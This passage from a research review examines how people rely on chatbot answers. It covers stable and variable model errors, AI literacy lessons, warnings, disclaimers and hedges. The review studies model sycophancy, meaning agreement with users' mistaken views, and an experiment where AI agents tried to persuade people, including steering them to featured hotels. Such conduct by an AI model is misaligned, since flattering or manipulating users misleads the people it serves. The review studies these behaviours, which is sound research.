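Suppose a better model cuts the uncertain questions in the example from 100 to 20 and always answers the other 80 correctly. The 50 stable errors remain. A single answer is now right 94% of the time, and only 10 of the 60 wrong first answers are variable errors. Sampling each question ten times would expose those 10, or 17% of all errors, compared with 50% before. The AUROC falls from 0.72 to 0.58. When all ten samples agree, the chance of an error is 5.1%, hardly lower than the 6% for a single answer.

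If real models develop like this, randomness will explain a shrinking share of their mistakes. People would also need to learn that a chatbot can give the same wrong answer every time, and showing them answers that change doesn't teach that.

Some of the evidence fits this prediction. In tests of open models from 2024 by Tan and colleagues, larger models made far fewer variable errors than smaller ones, while the number of stable errors stayed level or rose slightly. GPT-6.2 Astra, a more recent model, was right at least once in four tries on 97.9% of questions at both low and very high reasoning effort (how much the model works through a problem before answering). The extra reasoning removed nearly all of the errors that repeating the question could have exposed, but left the others. Most of the other models also shifted in this direction with more effort, usually by much less, but Gemini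 4 Neon moved the other way.

Althoubi tested the effect of reasoning by switching it on and off in the same two open models, which answered each question eight times. In all ten comparisons, two wrong answers to the same question were more likely to match when reasoning was on. On one set of difficult science questions, the probability of a match rose from 65% to 77% for the smaller model. The models also made fewer errors with reasoning on. The share of questions on which fewer than half of the answers were right fell from 37% to 14% on average. Users of such models would therefore see fewer errors, but asking again would be less likely to reveal those that remained.

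The evidence from comparisons between models is more mixed. GPT-6.2 Sol is far more accurate than GPT-6 Luna, but almost the same share of each model's errors persists over four tries. On their strictest measure, averaged over all 18 models, Kelly and colleagues attribute about half of the shortfall to questions that a model got wrong on all six tries, and half to questions that it got right on some of them. So it is too early to say that current models' remaining errors are mostly stable.

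The number of variable errors has fallen much more clearly. If a user asked Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite each question three more times, a wrong first answer would be followed by a right one on about 15 of every 100 questions. This would happen on about two in 100 questions with Claude Fable 5.2, about one in 100 with GPT-6.2 Sol, and about one in 1,000 with GPT-6.2 Astra at very high effort. A user of the best models who routinely asked again would mostly be repeating questions the model had already answered correctly.

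Rare errors also make any warning sign harder to test and to use. *Decision and System One models in rheumatology* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna made too few mistakes on a specialist exam for the researchers to judge whether the models' confidence separated right answers from wrong ones. The study measured confidence by the probability a model assigned to its answer, not by repeated samples. When the researchers withheld Luna's answers with a probability below 90%, only three of the 37 withheld answers in Spanish and four of the 45 in English were wrong.

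Asking a different model can expose some errors that asking the same model again can't. Tan and colleagues found that Llama3.1-70B consistently made the same errors on only 9.6% of the questions on which the open model Qwen2.5-14B made stable errors. Current models may share more of their errors. In one group of spatial puzzles in *Humanity's First Exam*, 15 of the 18 models failed on the same question, although they rarely failed on the other three.

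## Do lessons about how language models work reduce reliance on wrong answers?

In October 2024, 36 pupils in their last year at Estonian high schools solved maths puzzles with advice from ChatGPT. About half had just read a short lesson on how the chatbot works. Puppart and Aru (2025), in *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, recorded how often the pupils accepted wrong advice and how often they rejected right advice, which makes it possible to check whether the lesson helped them tell the two apart or only made them more cautious.

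### The Estonian experiment

Every pupil read a general introduction to ChatGPT and its uses. Puppart and Aru randomly chose some to also read the lesson, which took about three and a half minutes. It started with next-word prediction. Pupils learned that "furry" is a more likely ending for "The dog is" than "bottle", and that ChatGPT calculates such probabilities from what it learned in training. The lesson then covered how to write prompts and listed ChatGPT's weaknesses, with screenshots of invented facts, social bias and mistakes in simple maths and logic. It ended with advice to ask the same question several times, ask for the reasoning, and check facts in other sources.

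The pupils then saw eight puzzles, each with a screenshot of GPT-4o's solution. Four of the solutions were right and four were wrong. For each puzzle, pupils decided whether to use the solution, and if they declined, they picked an answer from four alternatives.

Pupils who had read the lesson accepted 48.7% of the wrong answers, compared with 55.9% in the other group, a difference that could be due to chance. They also rejected 36.8% of the right answers, compared with 19.1%, a statistically significant difference. The table shows these averages converted into d′, which measures discernment, and c, which measures caution.

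| | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the lesson | 80.9% | 55.9% | 0.73 | −0.51 |
| With the lesson | 63.2% | 48.7% | 0.37 | −0.15 |

For the lesson group, d′ is z(63.2%) − z(48.7%) = 0.336 − (−0.033) = 0.37. At face value, the lesson made pupils more cautious and halved their ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. If a chatbot is wrong 10% of the time and people are right half the time after rejecting an answer, the same changes in acceptance would lower their accuracy by about 8 percentage points.

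### How much 36 pupils can establish

With so few pupils, these figures are very uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for the change in overreliance runs from a fall of 27 percentage points to a rise of 13. The lesson may have almost halved the number of errors pupils accepted, or it may have increased it. The interval for the rise in underreliance runs from 2 to 33 points.

Puppart and Aru suggest that even a larger study would probably not find a large effect on overreliance, but their data don't rule one out. If the true effect were the 7 points they observed, a study would need about 260 pupils in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

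The evidence for added caution is stronger than the evidence for lost discernment. If all 288 decisions (36 pupils, eight puzzles each) are treated as independent, the interval for the rise in caution (c) is about 0.1 to 0.7. The interval for the change in discernment (d′) runs from a fall of about 1.0 to a rise of 0.25, so discernment may not have changed. Both intervals are probably too narrow because they ignore differences between puzzles. Pupils rejected two of the right answers more than 40% of the time and the other two only 14% of the time, so different puzzles could have given a different result.

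Added caution could explain the whole pattern. If the lesson group had been as able as the other group to tell right answers from wrong ones (d′) and had differed only in its willingness to accept answers (c), it would have accepted about 70% of the right answers and 42% of the wrong ones. Its actual rates of 63% and 49% are within the margin of error of those figures. Puppart and Aru doubt that a general aversion to ChatGPT explains their results, because it should have reduced overreliance as well. It may have done so, since acceptance of wrong answers fell by 7 points, but the study was too small to measure a fall of that size reliably.

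The lesson also gave pupils a good reason to be wary of ChatGPT's answers to these tasks, because one of its examples of a ChatGPT mistake was a puzzle from the same competition archive as the test. A pupil who remembered that example would know that ChatGPT gets some of these puzzles wrong, but wouldn't know which ones.

Many pupils who rejected a wrong answer had probably not worked out the right one. Across both groups, pupils rejected wrong answers 69 times and then chose the right alternative 22 times (32%), while guessing among the four options would give 25%. The test also made caution look worse than it would be in daily life, because Puppart and Aru left ChatGPT's answer off the list of alternatives. A pupil who doubted a right answer could not return to it after working through the problem.

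Pupils in the lesson group agreed more strongly than the others that they now knew better how ChatGPT works and how to use it wisely. But they spent no longer on their decisions; both groups averaged about 1.6 minutes. Pupils who spent longer on wrong answers tended to accept fewer of them, and the same was true of right answers.

### Two earlier lessons

Two earlier experiments had more encouraging results. In *You’d Better Stop!* (2021), Chiang and Yin gave people a short text warning that an AI performs worse on data unlike the data it learned from. According to Puppart and Aru, the text reduced overreliance. They also describe a 2023 experiment by Morrill and Noetel in which a five-minute text on AI reduced both overreliance and underreliance, which suggests that people became better at judging when to rely on the AI.

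Puppart and Aru point out that earlier experiments used simulated AI systems, which people may trust differently from ChatGPT. The content of the lessons may matter too. Chiang and Yin told people when to doubt the AI, so people could follow it on familiar cases and take more care with unfamiliar ones. Learning that a language model predicts the next word doesn't help people judge when to doubt it, because the model produces right and wrong answers by the same process.

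### An explanation without a list of errors

The Estonian lesson explained how language models work and gave many examples of their failures, so either part could have caused the extra caution. Chen, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions*, tested something closer to explanation alone. They showed three groups one video each, all less than five minutes long. The "machine" video covered next-word prediction, how a model uses context, and the random choice among likely words. The "tool" video covered uses and tips, and the "companion" video presented language models as caring social partners. A fourth group watched no video.

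In the first of two experiments, with 470 US adults, people who watched the machine video felt more positive about language models than people who saw no video, and more confident that they could get a model to do what they wanted. The two groups did not differ reliably in how much they trusted a model's answers, possibly because the video never mentioned that answers can be wrong.

The second experiment measured reliance among 604 US adults who had no background in computing and used chatbots at most once or twice a week. They answered eight factual questions, such as whether food takes 7 or 30 seconds to reach the stomach. Each question came with a paragraph from a fictional assistant called Theta, in a format adapted from *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025). Half of Theta's answers were right. Half of the right answers and half of the wrong ones contained a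 contradiction, which the researchers had planted so that only a careful reader would notice it.

The videos made no detectable difference to overall reliance. People gave the same answer as Theta 75% of the time after the machine video, 74% after the tool video, 77% after the companion video and 76% with no video.

After the machine video, people agreed with 57% of the contradictory answers, compared with 62% across all four groups, which works out to about 64% for the other three. Agreement with consistent answers was 87% after the machine video and 85% across all groups. The machine video's effect on how people responded to contradictions was statistically significant in a planned comparison. Chen and colleagues suggest that describing language models as machines may help people stay vigilant.

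### Visible flaws and errors

A drop in the number of people who accept contradictory answers doesn't show that fewer people accept wrong ones. Readers can notice a contradiction by comparing two sentences on the screen, but to notice an error they have to compare the answer with what they know or can look up.

One question for Theta was whether people can scuba dive at Port Royal, a sunken city in Jamaica. In one version, Theta correctly said they can, but added that the government had completely banned diving there. In another, Theta wrongly said they can't and gave a coherent explanation, that the water was too deep for recreational divers. Someone who judges answers by whether they are internally consistent would reject the right answer and accept the wrong one.

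Overall, people were much less likely to agree with Theta when an answer contained a contradiction, but their own answers were right 45% of the time with or without one. The researchers had planted contradictions equally often in right and wrong answers, so people who rejected contradictory answers rejected about as many right ones as wrong ones.

People were also bad at telling Theta's right answers from its wrong ones. They agreed with 80% of the wrong answers and 71% of the right ones (a d′ of about −0.3). The difference could be due to chance, but Chen and colleagues suggest that people already held mistaken beliefs that matched the wrong answers. The researchers expected people not to know the answers, so they did not test whether the videos affected agreement with right and wrong answers differently. It is therefore unknown how the machine video affected discernment, if at all.

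Noticing contradictions could still help users of a real chatbot if contradictions are more common in wrong answers. Suppose 100 of 1,000 answers are wrong, and contradictions appear in 20% of the wrong answers and 5% of the right ones. A reader who notices every contradiction would find them in 20 wrong answers and 45 right ones. Rejecting all 65 would discard more than twice as many right answers as wrong ones, so it is better to look those answers up, as with disagreement between two samples.

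There is some evidence that contradictions make people want to check. Participants wrote a follow-up question for 43% of the contradictory answers and 22% of the consistent ones. Theta could not reply, so the experiment could not test whether checking would have led them to the right answer.

People often miss flaws that point to an error. In one of the Estonian puzzles, ChatGPT's working gave an object a weight of −200 grams, and 19 of the 36 pupils accepted the answer. In another, it used an age that was not on the list of possible ages, and 21 pupils accepted the result. A lesson that taught people to read the working closely could help in such cases, but not when a wrong answer has no visible flaw.

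### Training with practice

In *Teaching Students to Question the Machine*, Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues (2026) ran a two-hour workshop at a French middle school for pupils aged 13 to 15. The pupils learned how language models generate text and why a fluent answer can be incomplete or wrong. Then, in small groups, they predicted whether a prompt would get a satisfactory answer, tried it, judged the reply, and rewrote the prompt or continued the conversation if necessary.

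Two days later, 76 pupils from the workshop and 40 others solved six science problems with a live chatbot. Each problem came with a suggested prompt, but three of the prompts left out information the chatbot needed, which made a vague or incomplete answer likely. The pupils did not know this.

The workshop group accepted 52% of the poor prompts, compared with 67% in the other group. They accepted 74% of the good prompts, compared with the other group's 79%, but this difference could be chance. After accepting a poor prompt, they asked a follow-up question 59% of the time, compared with 28% for the other group. Their final answers scored slightly higher, averaging 11.4 out of 20 against 10.3.

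These figures are more promising than the Estonian ones, but they mostly concern prompts. Clerc and colleagues calculated d′, which here measures how well pupils told good prompts from poor ones, not right answers from wrong ones. It was 0.53 for the workshop group and 0.28 for the others, and the difference was not statistically significant.

The study came closest to measuring whether pupils could tell right answers from wrong ones when it asked them whether each reply was correct. After the workshop, their judgements depended more on the quality of the prompt, as they should if good prompts produced better replies. However, the researchers did not keep the conversations, to protect pupils' privacy, so they had to infer the quality of each reply from the prompt. They also analysed only the cases in which a pupil had accepted the suggested prompt.

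The groups may also have differed from the start. Whole classes joined one group or the other according to their timetables, so pupils were not assigned at random, and Clerc and colleagues had no measure of their earlier ability in science. They also excluded 27 pupils who attended the workshop but missed the test, and another 19 who did not finish all six problems. If the workshop pupils who missed the test were weaker or less motivated, their absence could explain the workshop group's one-point advantage.

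#### Playing the part of the model

*Train Yourself as an LLM* (Fan, Ge and colleagues, 2026) tested LLMimic, a game in which people play a language model during its training. Players first predict the next token, then imitate example answers, and finally choose the better of two answers according to a reward score. After each choice, they see their score change and read a short explanation, for instance of why models invent facts. The game takes about 15 minutes.

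The researchers randomly assigned 274 US adults to play the game or watch a video on the history of AI. Each person then talked to an AI agent that tried to influence them. One agent asked for a donation to the charity Save the Children, another asked for money for no particular cause, and a third steered people towards featured hotels. People knew they would not pay real money.

People who had played the game had 42% lower odds of being persuaded. The confidence interval runs from 4% to 65%, so the true effect could be very small. Being persuaded about a charity donation is also different from relying on a wrong answer.

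Only the players became harder to persuade, and a loss of trust did not explain this, because both groups lost about the same amount. On a seven-point scale, trust fell from 5.1 to 4.7 among players and from 4.9 to 4.5 among people who watched the video. Players also scored higher on a questionnaire about AI literacy, but people with higher scores were no less likely to be persuaded.

Persuasion fell in all three scenarios, including the honest ones. Fan and colleagues acknowledge that the game may make people more resistant to persuasion in general, whether it is manipulative or legitimate. They also see some signs of discernment. Among people who agreed to pay, players gave more to the charity than the other group did ($72 against $63) and less to the agent with no stated cause ($43 against $61). This evidence is weak because it leaves out everyone who refused to pay.

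The game also included examples of manipulation and an exercise in producing persuasive messages. This material may have made players more resistant, whether or not they better understood how models learn.

#### Training against agreeable answers

*The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy* (Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene, 2026) examined a more specific weakness, *sycophancy*, which is a model's tendency to agree with users even when they are wrong. The researchers asked 60 adults with little chatbot experience to rank items by their usefulness in a survival situation. Participants made a first ranking, discussed it with GPT-4o, and then submitted a final one. They did this twice before the training and twice after it.

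All 60 participants watched a short video on AI literacy that mentioned sycophancy. A second video gave 28 of them general advice on prompts. The other 32 learned ways to counter sycophancy, such as leaving their own assumptions out of a prompt, asking for criticism and requesting evidence.

The training against sycophancy did not detectably improve people's final rankings, and it did not reduce the share of their mistaken choices that reappeared in the chatbot's advice. It did lower the odds that the chatbot would repeat a mistaken choice at the same place in the ranking, by about 74%. On a related measure, the chatbot's rankings had followed those of the trained group more closely before the training, so part of the improvement may be a return to a normal level.

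The experiment can't show whether general AI literacy helps, because both groups watched the video teaching it. Final accuracy did not change detectably between the earlier and later tasks, so there is no sign that the video improved anyone's decisions. But with 60 people, the experiment could easily have missed a modest improvement.

### Explanation compared with practice

The French workshop gives some reason to think that practice changes behaviour more than explanation does. But none of these experiments compared the two directly, and the workshop included both. It also lasted two hours, while the Estonian lesson and the videos took less than five minutes each, so two hours of explanation alone might have worked as well.

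The tests also favoured teaching through practice. The French pupils practised improving prompts and continuing a conversation, and were then tested on whether they did so. The Estonian pupils read that they should ask ChatGPT several times, but they couldn't do this in their test because they had only screenshots.

Practice could still raise accuracy without improving discernment. In the accuracy formula, explanation is mainly meant to change which answers people accept (*Ar* and *Aw*). Practice with prompts can also lower the chatbot's error rate (*e*), because a prompt that includes the necessary details tends to get a better answer. Practice with checking can raise the chance that people end up right after rejecting an answer (*q*). The French results fit this account. After accepting a poor prompt, workshop pupils who asked more follow-up questions produced better final answers, but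 the improvement in telling prompts apart was too small to distinguish from chance.

Pupils who had not taken the workshop gave worse final answers when they replaced a good prompt with their own than when they accepted it. Workshop pupils' answers did not get worse when they did this. Advice to question the chatbot may therefore make answers worse if people do not know how to ask a better question.

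The pupils mostly learned to deal with incomplete answers, which a better prompt can often fix, but a complete, confidently worded wrong answer about a medicine is a different problem. Clerc and colleagues excluded fact-checking against outside sources from the workshop, and none of the other experiments had people practise it and then measured whether they accepted fewer wrong answers. This gap is serious because looking things up is the check most likely to expose an error that the chatbot repeats every time.

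Questionnaires are a poor way to judge whether this teaching works. The Estonian pupils felt better informed but rejected more right answers. In the French study, pupils' self-reported knowledge and views of AI did not predict how well they did (a correlation of 0.01). A school that judged its AI lessons by questionnaire could keep a lesson that made pupils' decisions worse.

Lessons could also tell people how well a model performs at different kinds of task. Ibrahim and colleagues recommend simple summaries of this, since most people can't interpret a benchmark score of 85%. They also suggest reporting how a model is expected to behave, to correct the wrong conclusions that people draw from its successes on other tasks. Like the warning in Chiang and Yin's experiment, this information would give people a reason to trust some answers more than others. The summaries would need frequent updates,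 because a current model may do well at tasks that were listed as weaknesses in 2024.

### What the experiments reveal about randomness

None of these experiments isolates the effect of learning that a chatbot's answers vary. In the Estonian lesson, this was one tip among many. Pupils read that ChatGPT may answer the same question differently because it works with probabilities. They were advised to ask several times in slightly different words and choose the most suitable response. The tip mixes random variation with the effect of rewording, and it doesn't include a way to tell which response is right.

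Chen and colleagues mentioned randomness in two of their three videos. Viewers of the machine video learned that a model picks one of the most probable words, so it can respond differently to identical text. In the tool video, a woman asks for hobby ideas twice and gets running, painting and cooking the first time and biking, reading and kayaking the second. The researchers reported that viewers were warier of contradictory answers only after the machine video. This suggests that mentioning randomness is not enough by itself, though the tool video presented variation as a benefit and the two videos differed in many other ways. Comparisons with the companion video can't isolate the effect of mentioning randomness either, because that video left randomness out but also described language models as social beings.

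Each contradiction in that experiment was also within a single answer. Participants never saw two answers to the same question and could not ask for another, so even a large effect of the machine video would not have shown that they understood sampling or could use it.

The workshop and the game are both limited because they taught several things at once. The game may also mislead players about randomness, since losing points for choosing the wrong token could suggest that a model always has one correct next word. Swoopes and colleagues dealt with randomness more directly, but they showed people several answers instead of teaching them why answers differ.

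A better test would randomly assign people to two groups and give both the same lesson, with an added passage on sampling for one group and an unrelated passage of equal length for the other. Everyone would then use a live chatbot that they could question again. The researchers would need to know in advance which of its errors vary when a question is repeated and which are stable. If the sampling passage works as intended, people who read it should ask again more often and accept fewer of the variable errors, but accept right answers and stable errors about as often as the other group. If they instead accept fewer answers of every kind by a similar amount, that would suggest the passage made them more cautious in general.

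## Do warnings and statements of uncertainty reduce reliance on wrong answers?

People may have forgotten a lesson about chatbots by the time they need it. A notice beside the answer avoids that problem and costs a company almost nothing to add. Researchers have tested general warnings, which are the same for every answer, as well as hedges and confidence scores, which apply to a particular answer.

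### Telling people that answers vary

A limited search found no experiment that isolated the effect of telling users that asking again may produce a different answer. Studies of other warnings therefore provide only indirect evidence about whether this one works.

In the closest study, Swoopes and colleagues told 19 participants to imagine asking GPT-4 the same question on ten separate occasions. The participants also saw all ten answers, so the study can't separate the effect of the message from that of the display. It found no statistically significant change in trust.

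*Demystifying the oracle* (2026) describes a game based on Twenty Questions that teaches players that AI answers vary. In one round, Gemini 2.5 Flash answered "Yes" when a player asked whether the secret object was relatively small. When the program generated a new answer from the same conversation, Gemini gave the opposite answer. The demonstration doesn't show whether players then accept fewer wrong answers.

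A disclosure that answers vary would tell many users something new. *Beliefs and Misconceptions around Integrated Conversational AI* (2026) studied 20 people, mostly young women, as they used Microsoft's Copilot. They commonly believed that the same question would get the same response later if Copilot's sources hadn't changed, though a few saw the quality of its responses as a matter of chance. When Copilot didn't give them what they wanted, they often blamed their own prompts, so they might not think of chance as an explanation.

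People who notice variation may come to doubt the chatbot as a whole. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, participants who answered questions with ChatGPT's help said that inconsistencies, including changes in its answer when they asked again, affected how much they relied on it. One participant gave a different answer from ChatGPT's after seeing inconsistencies and said, "I don't trust it as much." A notice that answers may contradict each other would probably have a weaker effect than seeing actual contradictions.

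### What a notice can change by itself

Suppose a user knows nothing about a subject and goes only by whether an answer carries a warning. The user accepts a share *a* of the answers without a warning and a smaller share *b* of the answers with one. If the warning appears on a share *sr* of right answers and a share *sw* of wrong ones, the user accepts these shares of right and wrong answers:

*Ar* = *a* − *sr* × (*a* − *b*)

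*Aw* = *a* − *sw* × (*a* − *b*)

The difference between them is

*Ar* − *Aw* = (*sw* − *sr*) × (*a* − *b*)

A disclaimer under every answer makes both *sr* and *sw* 100%, so the difference is zero however strongly the user reacts. The difference is also zero when hedges are placed at random. If a user accepts 90% of answers without a hedge and 40% of answers with one, random hedges on a fifth of all answers lower acceptance from 90% to 80% for right and wrong answers alike. If hedges instead appear on 60% of wrong answers and 15% of right ones, acceptance falls to 60% for wrong answers and 82.5% for right ones.

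Real users also judge what an answer says. A general warning can help them tell right answers from wrong ones if it makes them read more closely or look something up, because those steps produce evidence about whether a particular answer is right. Telling users that AI answers vary can help only in this way, and asking again would expose only errors that change from one answer to the next.

A warning can also describe where errors are likely. Blanchard and colleagues report that Cabrera and colleagues improved people's error checking and appropriate reliance in three domains by describing the situations in which an AI tended to fail. Everyone reads the same text, but it gives them more reason to doubt some answers than others, so *sw* can be higher than *sr*.

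### Warnings that apply to every answer

Urging people to be sceptical had almost no effect in the experiment with the most data. Peters and Scharlau (2025), in *Interacting with fallible AI*, had 131 German speakers classify 216 images, first alone and then, at least a day later, with advice from a simulated AI. Some participants sorted abstract shapes into two types, and others judged whether pictures were real photographs or AI-generated. The advice was right about 90% of the time at the beginning and end of the second session, but its expected accuracy fell in steps to 45% in the middle.

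Peters and Scharlau told one group that the AI generally did well but might make some errors, and that they should use its advice. They gave the other group the same information but added that errors could be obvious to humans and that intuition was a useful guide to the less obvious ones. They advised this group to stay cautious and decide for themselves when to rely on the AI.

The group told to be cautious accepted 44.2% of the wrong advice and 85.1% of the right advice, while the other group accepted 46.0% and 85.9%. Discernment (d′), calculated from these rates, was 1.19 with the call for caution and 1.17 without it. People who had disagreed with the AI in the first session switched to its right advice 74% of the time in both groups. They switched to its wrong advice 34% of the time with the call for caution and 35% without it.

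Peters and Scharlau also estimated how much the advice improved each person's classifications. Correct advice helped the group urged to be cautious slightly less than it helped the other group, while wrong advice harmed both groups about equally. The researchers ran each task in a laboratory and online, and found any sign of a benefit from urging caution in only one of the four versions, the laboratory task with shapes.

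The result shows that a stronger appeal, made once before the task, added little to a mild one. Both groups knew that the AI could err, so we can't conclude that warnings are useless. People also had their own first impressions of each image, which may have mattered more than the instructions.

Participants who reported more trust in the AI gained more from right advice (a correlation of 0.38) and lost more from wrong advice (−0.39), as one would expect if trust mostly affects how readily people accept advice of any kind. According to the paper's abstract, trust rose as the advice got worse, but according to its results section and a summary by TRR 318, the research programme behind the study, trust fell.

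#### The same disclaimer in two tasks

In *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024) obtained a more promising result for a written disclaimer, but in only one of two tasks. Blanchard and colleagues discuss this experiment, which tested three remedies for overreliance with 400 people. Participants answered two hard questions from the LSAT, the US law school admission test, and estimated the number of beans in two jars. They answered each question alone, read advice from GPT-4o, and answered again. The researchers randomly varied the quality of the advice.

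One group saw plain advice. A second group's advice always ended with a reminder to verify it because the model might not know the full context. A third group saw advice with highlighting on words to which the model had assigned a low probability. A fourth saw advice that gave arguments for an answer without stating it, so readers had to work it out themselves.

The table includes only cases in which a person's first answer differed from the advice. For the beans, advice was "right" if it was closer to the truth than the person's own estimate, and a person "switched" if they moved more than halfway towards it. The last two columns are calculated from the published rates.

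| Task and version of the advice | Switched to right advice | Switched to wrong advice | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic, plain | 66% | 56% | 0.26 | −0.28 |
| Logic, disclaimer | 71% | 44% | 0.70 | −0.20 |
| Logic, highlighting | 52% | 38% | 0.36 | 0.13 |
| Logic, answer not stated | 58% | 37% | 0.53 | 0.07 |
| Beans, plain | 80% | 61% | 0.56 | −0.56 |
| Beans, disclaimer | 74% | 53% | 0.57 | −0.36 |
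| Beans, highlighting | 80% | 58% | 0.64 | −0.52 |
| Beans, answer not stated | 45% | 45% | 0.00 | 0.13 |

On the logic questions, people who saw the disclaimer switched to wrong advice less often and to right advice slightly more often. On the bean jars, the disclaimer reduced switching to right and wrong advice by similar amounts. People there became more cautious but no better at telling right advice from wrong, and the added caution could be due to chance.

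One possible reason is that the disclaimer prompted people to check the advice, which they could do only for the logic questions. They could test an argument against the text of the question, but they couldn't count beans hidden behind other beans. However, people with the disclaimer spent about as long on the advice as people without it, which gives this explanation little support. They also could do little to follow the disclaimer's instruction, because the researchers had asked them not to consult outside sources and they couldn't ask questions about the advice, which was fixed text.

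The gain on the logic questions is also uncertain. For each group, Bo, Wan and Anderson divide the rate of switching to right advice by the rate of switching to wrong advice. The disclaimer raised this ratio from 1.17 to 1.62 (p = 0.04), but that was one of 36 comparisons, and the researchers did not correct for multiple tests. The ratio can also rise just because people become more cautious. In the invented warfarin example, the lesson that only added caution would raise it from 1.33 to 1.49. Caution alone doesn't raise d′, but the 95% confidence interval for its increase runs from about −0.1 to 1.0 if we treat the decisions as independent.

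The experiment also does not show how long such an effect would last. Half of the participants finished within ten minutes, and they saw the disclaimer four times. Bo, Wan and Anderson warn that regular users may learn to ignore the disclaimer.

#### Warnings in class and in medical training

In *Disclosures & Disclaimers*, Jessica Bo, Kumar and colleagues gave students in a Canadian university course on databases a tutor based on GPT-4 for an assignment that counted towards their grade. For about half of the 199 students who completed the assignment, the tutor ended its replies with a reminder to check them. Students answered the first question alone and then revised their answer with the tutor's help.

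The question was hard, and the tutor often misled students. Scores fell by 0.05 points out of 1 among students with the disclaimer and by 0.14 among those without it (p = 0.06). Students with the disclaimer also changed fewer parts of their answers (1.04 on average, compared with 1.26), though this difference could easily be due to chance.

The experiment did not measure responses to good advice separately, so students with the disclaimer may have recognized bad advice or just ignored more of what the tutor told them. They wrote longer messages to the tutor (26 words on average, compared with 22), which is a slight sign of greater engagement. None of them mentioned the disclaimer in their comments afterwards. Across the whole class, confidence in the answer rose by almost a point on a seven-point scale even though scores fell.

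The short notice in ChatGPT may have less effect. Blanchard and colleagues describe an experiment by Kıyak and colleagues in which medical students used ChatGPT to work on diagnoses, with or without the line "ChatGPT can make mistakes". The notice did not significantly change how they used its diagnostic advice. Blanchard and colleagues' summary doesn't report results separately for right and wrong advice or give the size of the effect, so a modest benefit remains possible. Students who already use ChatGPT will also have seen the line many times, so the group without it would poorly represent people who have never been warned.

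Blanchard and colleagues conclude that, of the measures they reviewed, general warnings have the weakest and most mixed effects, although they are among the easiest for an organization to add.

#### Effects after the AI has gone

A warning may affect what people learn from an AI more than what they do while using it. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* tested a simulated system that helped people classify images of dark and light cells. The system gave wrong advice on images in which 60% of the cells were dark. People warned that it could err misclassified 32% of these images, compared with 35% for people who weren't warned. On images with 40% dark cells, where the advice was right, the error rates were 5% with the warning and 3% without it.

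When people then worked without the system, those who had been warned misclassified 15% of the images with 60% dark cells, compared with 24% for those who had not. The warning seems to have kept some of them from adopting the system's mistake as their own rule. But it hardly protected them while the advice was on the screen, even though the task was easy enough that people who never had the system's help got only 4% of the same images wrong.

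#### Ratings of disclaimers

Todkar (2026), in *The Transparency Trap*, had 52 people rate short texts on medicine, finance and AI. The texts had a disclaimer in small type, in bold or in a banner at the top, or had none. People rated the disclaimer's influence at 3.23 out of 5 for small type, 3.40 for bold and 3.26 for the banner. They rated it at 3.12 even when there was no disclaimer, which suggests that the question measured little more than a habit of choosing answers near the middle.

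The study didn't give participants right and wrong advice to accept or reject, and it doesn't report whether trust was lower with a disclaimer than without one. In their comments, however, some participants took a disclaimer as a sign of honesty, and one said it increased their confidence because it made the AI seem aware of its limitations. A warning could therefore increase reliance in some people, though these comments don't show how many.

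### Hedges on medical answers

A chatbot can also express doubt about a particular answer. *I'm Not Sure, But…* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 404 US adults, who answered eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions and could use any source they liked. Most had help from a fictional AI search engine whose answers came from Microsoft's Copilot in July 2023. Four of its eight answers were wrong.

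One group saw the AI's answers without hedges. A second group saw first-person hedges, such as "I'm not sure, but it seems…", on half of the answers, and a third saw impersonal hedges, such as "It's not clear, but it seems…". A fourth group had no AI. The researchers placed the hedges at random, so a hedge did not indicate whether an answer was right.

First-person hedges nevertheless made people more accurate. People who saw them answered 73% of the questions correctly, compared with 64% of the questions for people who saw no hedges. People who saw impersonal hedges answered 68% correctly, but the difference between them and the no-hedge group could be due to chance. Kim and colleagues then looked at the AI's right and wrong answers separately, an analysis they had not planned. The table converts their estimates into acceptance rates, d′ and c.

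| Group and type of answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No hedges | 88.5% | 67.0% | 0.76 | −0.82 |
| First-person group, all answers | 90.2% | 52.2% | 1.24 | −0.67 |
| First-person group, hedged answers | 89.2% | 48.0% | 1.29 | −0.59 |
| First-person group, other answers | 92.9% | 56.4% | 1.31 | −0.81 |
| Impersonal group, all answers | 88.7% | 59.9% | 0.96 | −0.73 |
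| Impersonal group, hedged answers | 83.1% | 52.0% | 0.91 | −0.50 |
| Impersonal group, other answers | 94.8% | 67.2% | 1.18 | −1.04 |

People in the first-person group accepted far fewer wrong answers than people who saw no hedges, and about as many right ones. This should happen if people get better at telling right answers from wrong ones. But the improvement was as large for answers without a hedge as for answers with one. Within the group, a hedge made people stricter about the answer it appeared on (c rose from −0.81 to −0.59) but barely changed how well they told right answers from wrong ones (d′), as expected when hedges are placed at random.

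Seeing hedges on some answers may have made people more careful with all of them. People who saw first-person hedges reported searching the internet for 34% of the hedged answers and 23% of the others, compared with 19% of answers for people who saw no hedges. However, the groups did not differ significantly in where they looked for information, so chance may explain part of the gain.

The impersonal hedges did not have this wider effect. People in that group accepted 67% of the unhedged wrong answers, the same share as people who saw no hedges. They also accepted more of the unhedged right answers, so answers without a hedge may have looked safer.

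The group without AI did best, with 74% correct, but half of the AI's answers were wrong. If the AI had been wrong only 10% of the time and people had accepted its right and wrong answers at the same rates as in the study, accuracy would have been about 83% without hedges, 86% with first-person hedges, and 77% without AI. People would then have done better with the AI than without it, and first-person hedges would have raised accuracy by about 3 percentage points instead of 9.

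First-person hedges lowered people's willingness to use the system from 3.25 to 2.91 on a five-point scale, which may discourage companies from adding them. The hedges did not detectably change ratings of how trustworthy the system was.

### Matching the wording to the model's confidence

Hedges should work better if they appear more often on wrong answers. A model's own confidence could decide where to put them, provided it is reasonably accurate. Researchers often check this with the *expected calibration error*. They sort answers into groups by stated confidence, and then compare the average confidence in each group with the share of answers that were right:

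calibration error = sum over groups of (share of answers in the group) × |share right − average confidence|

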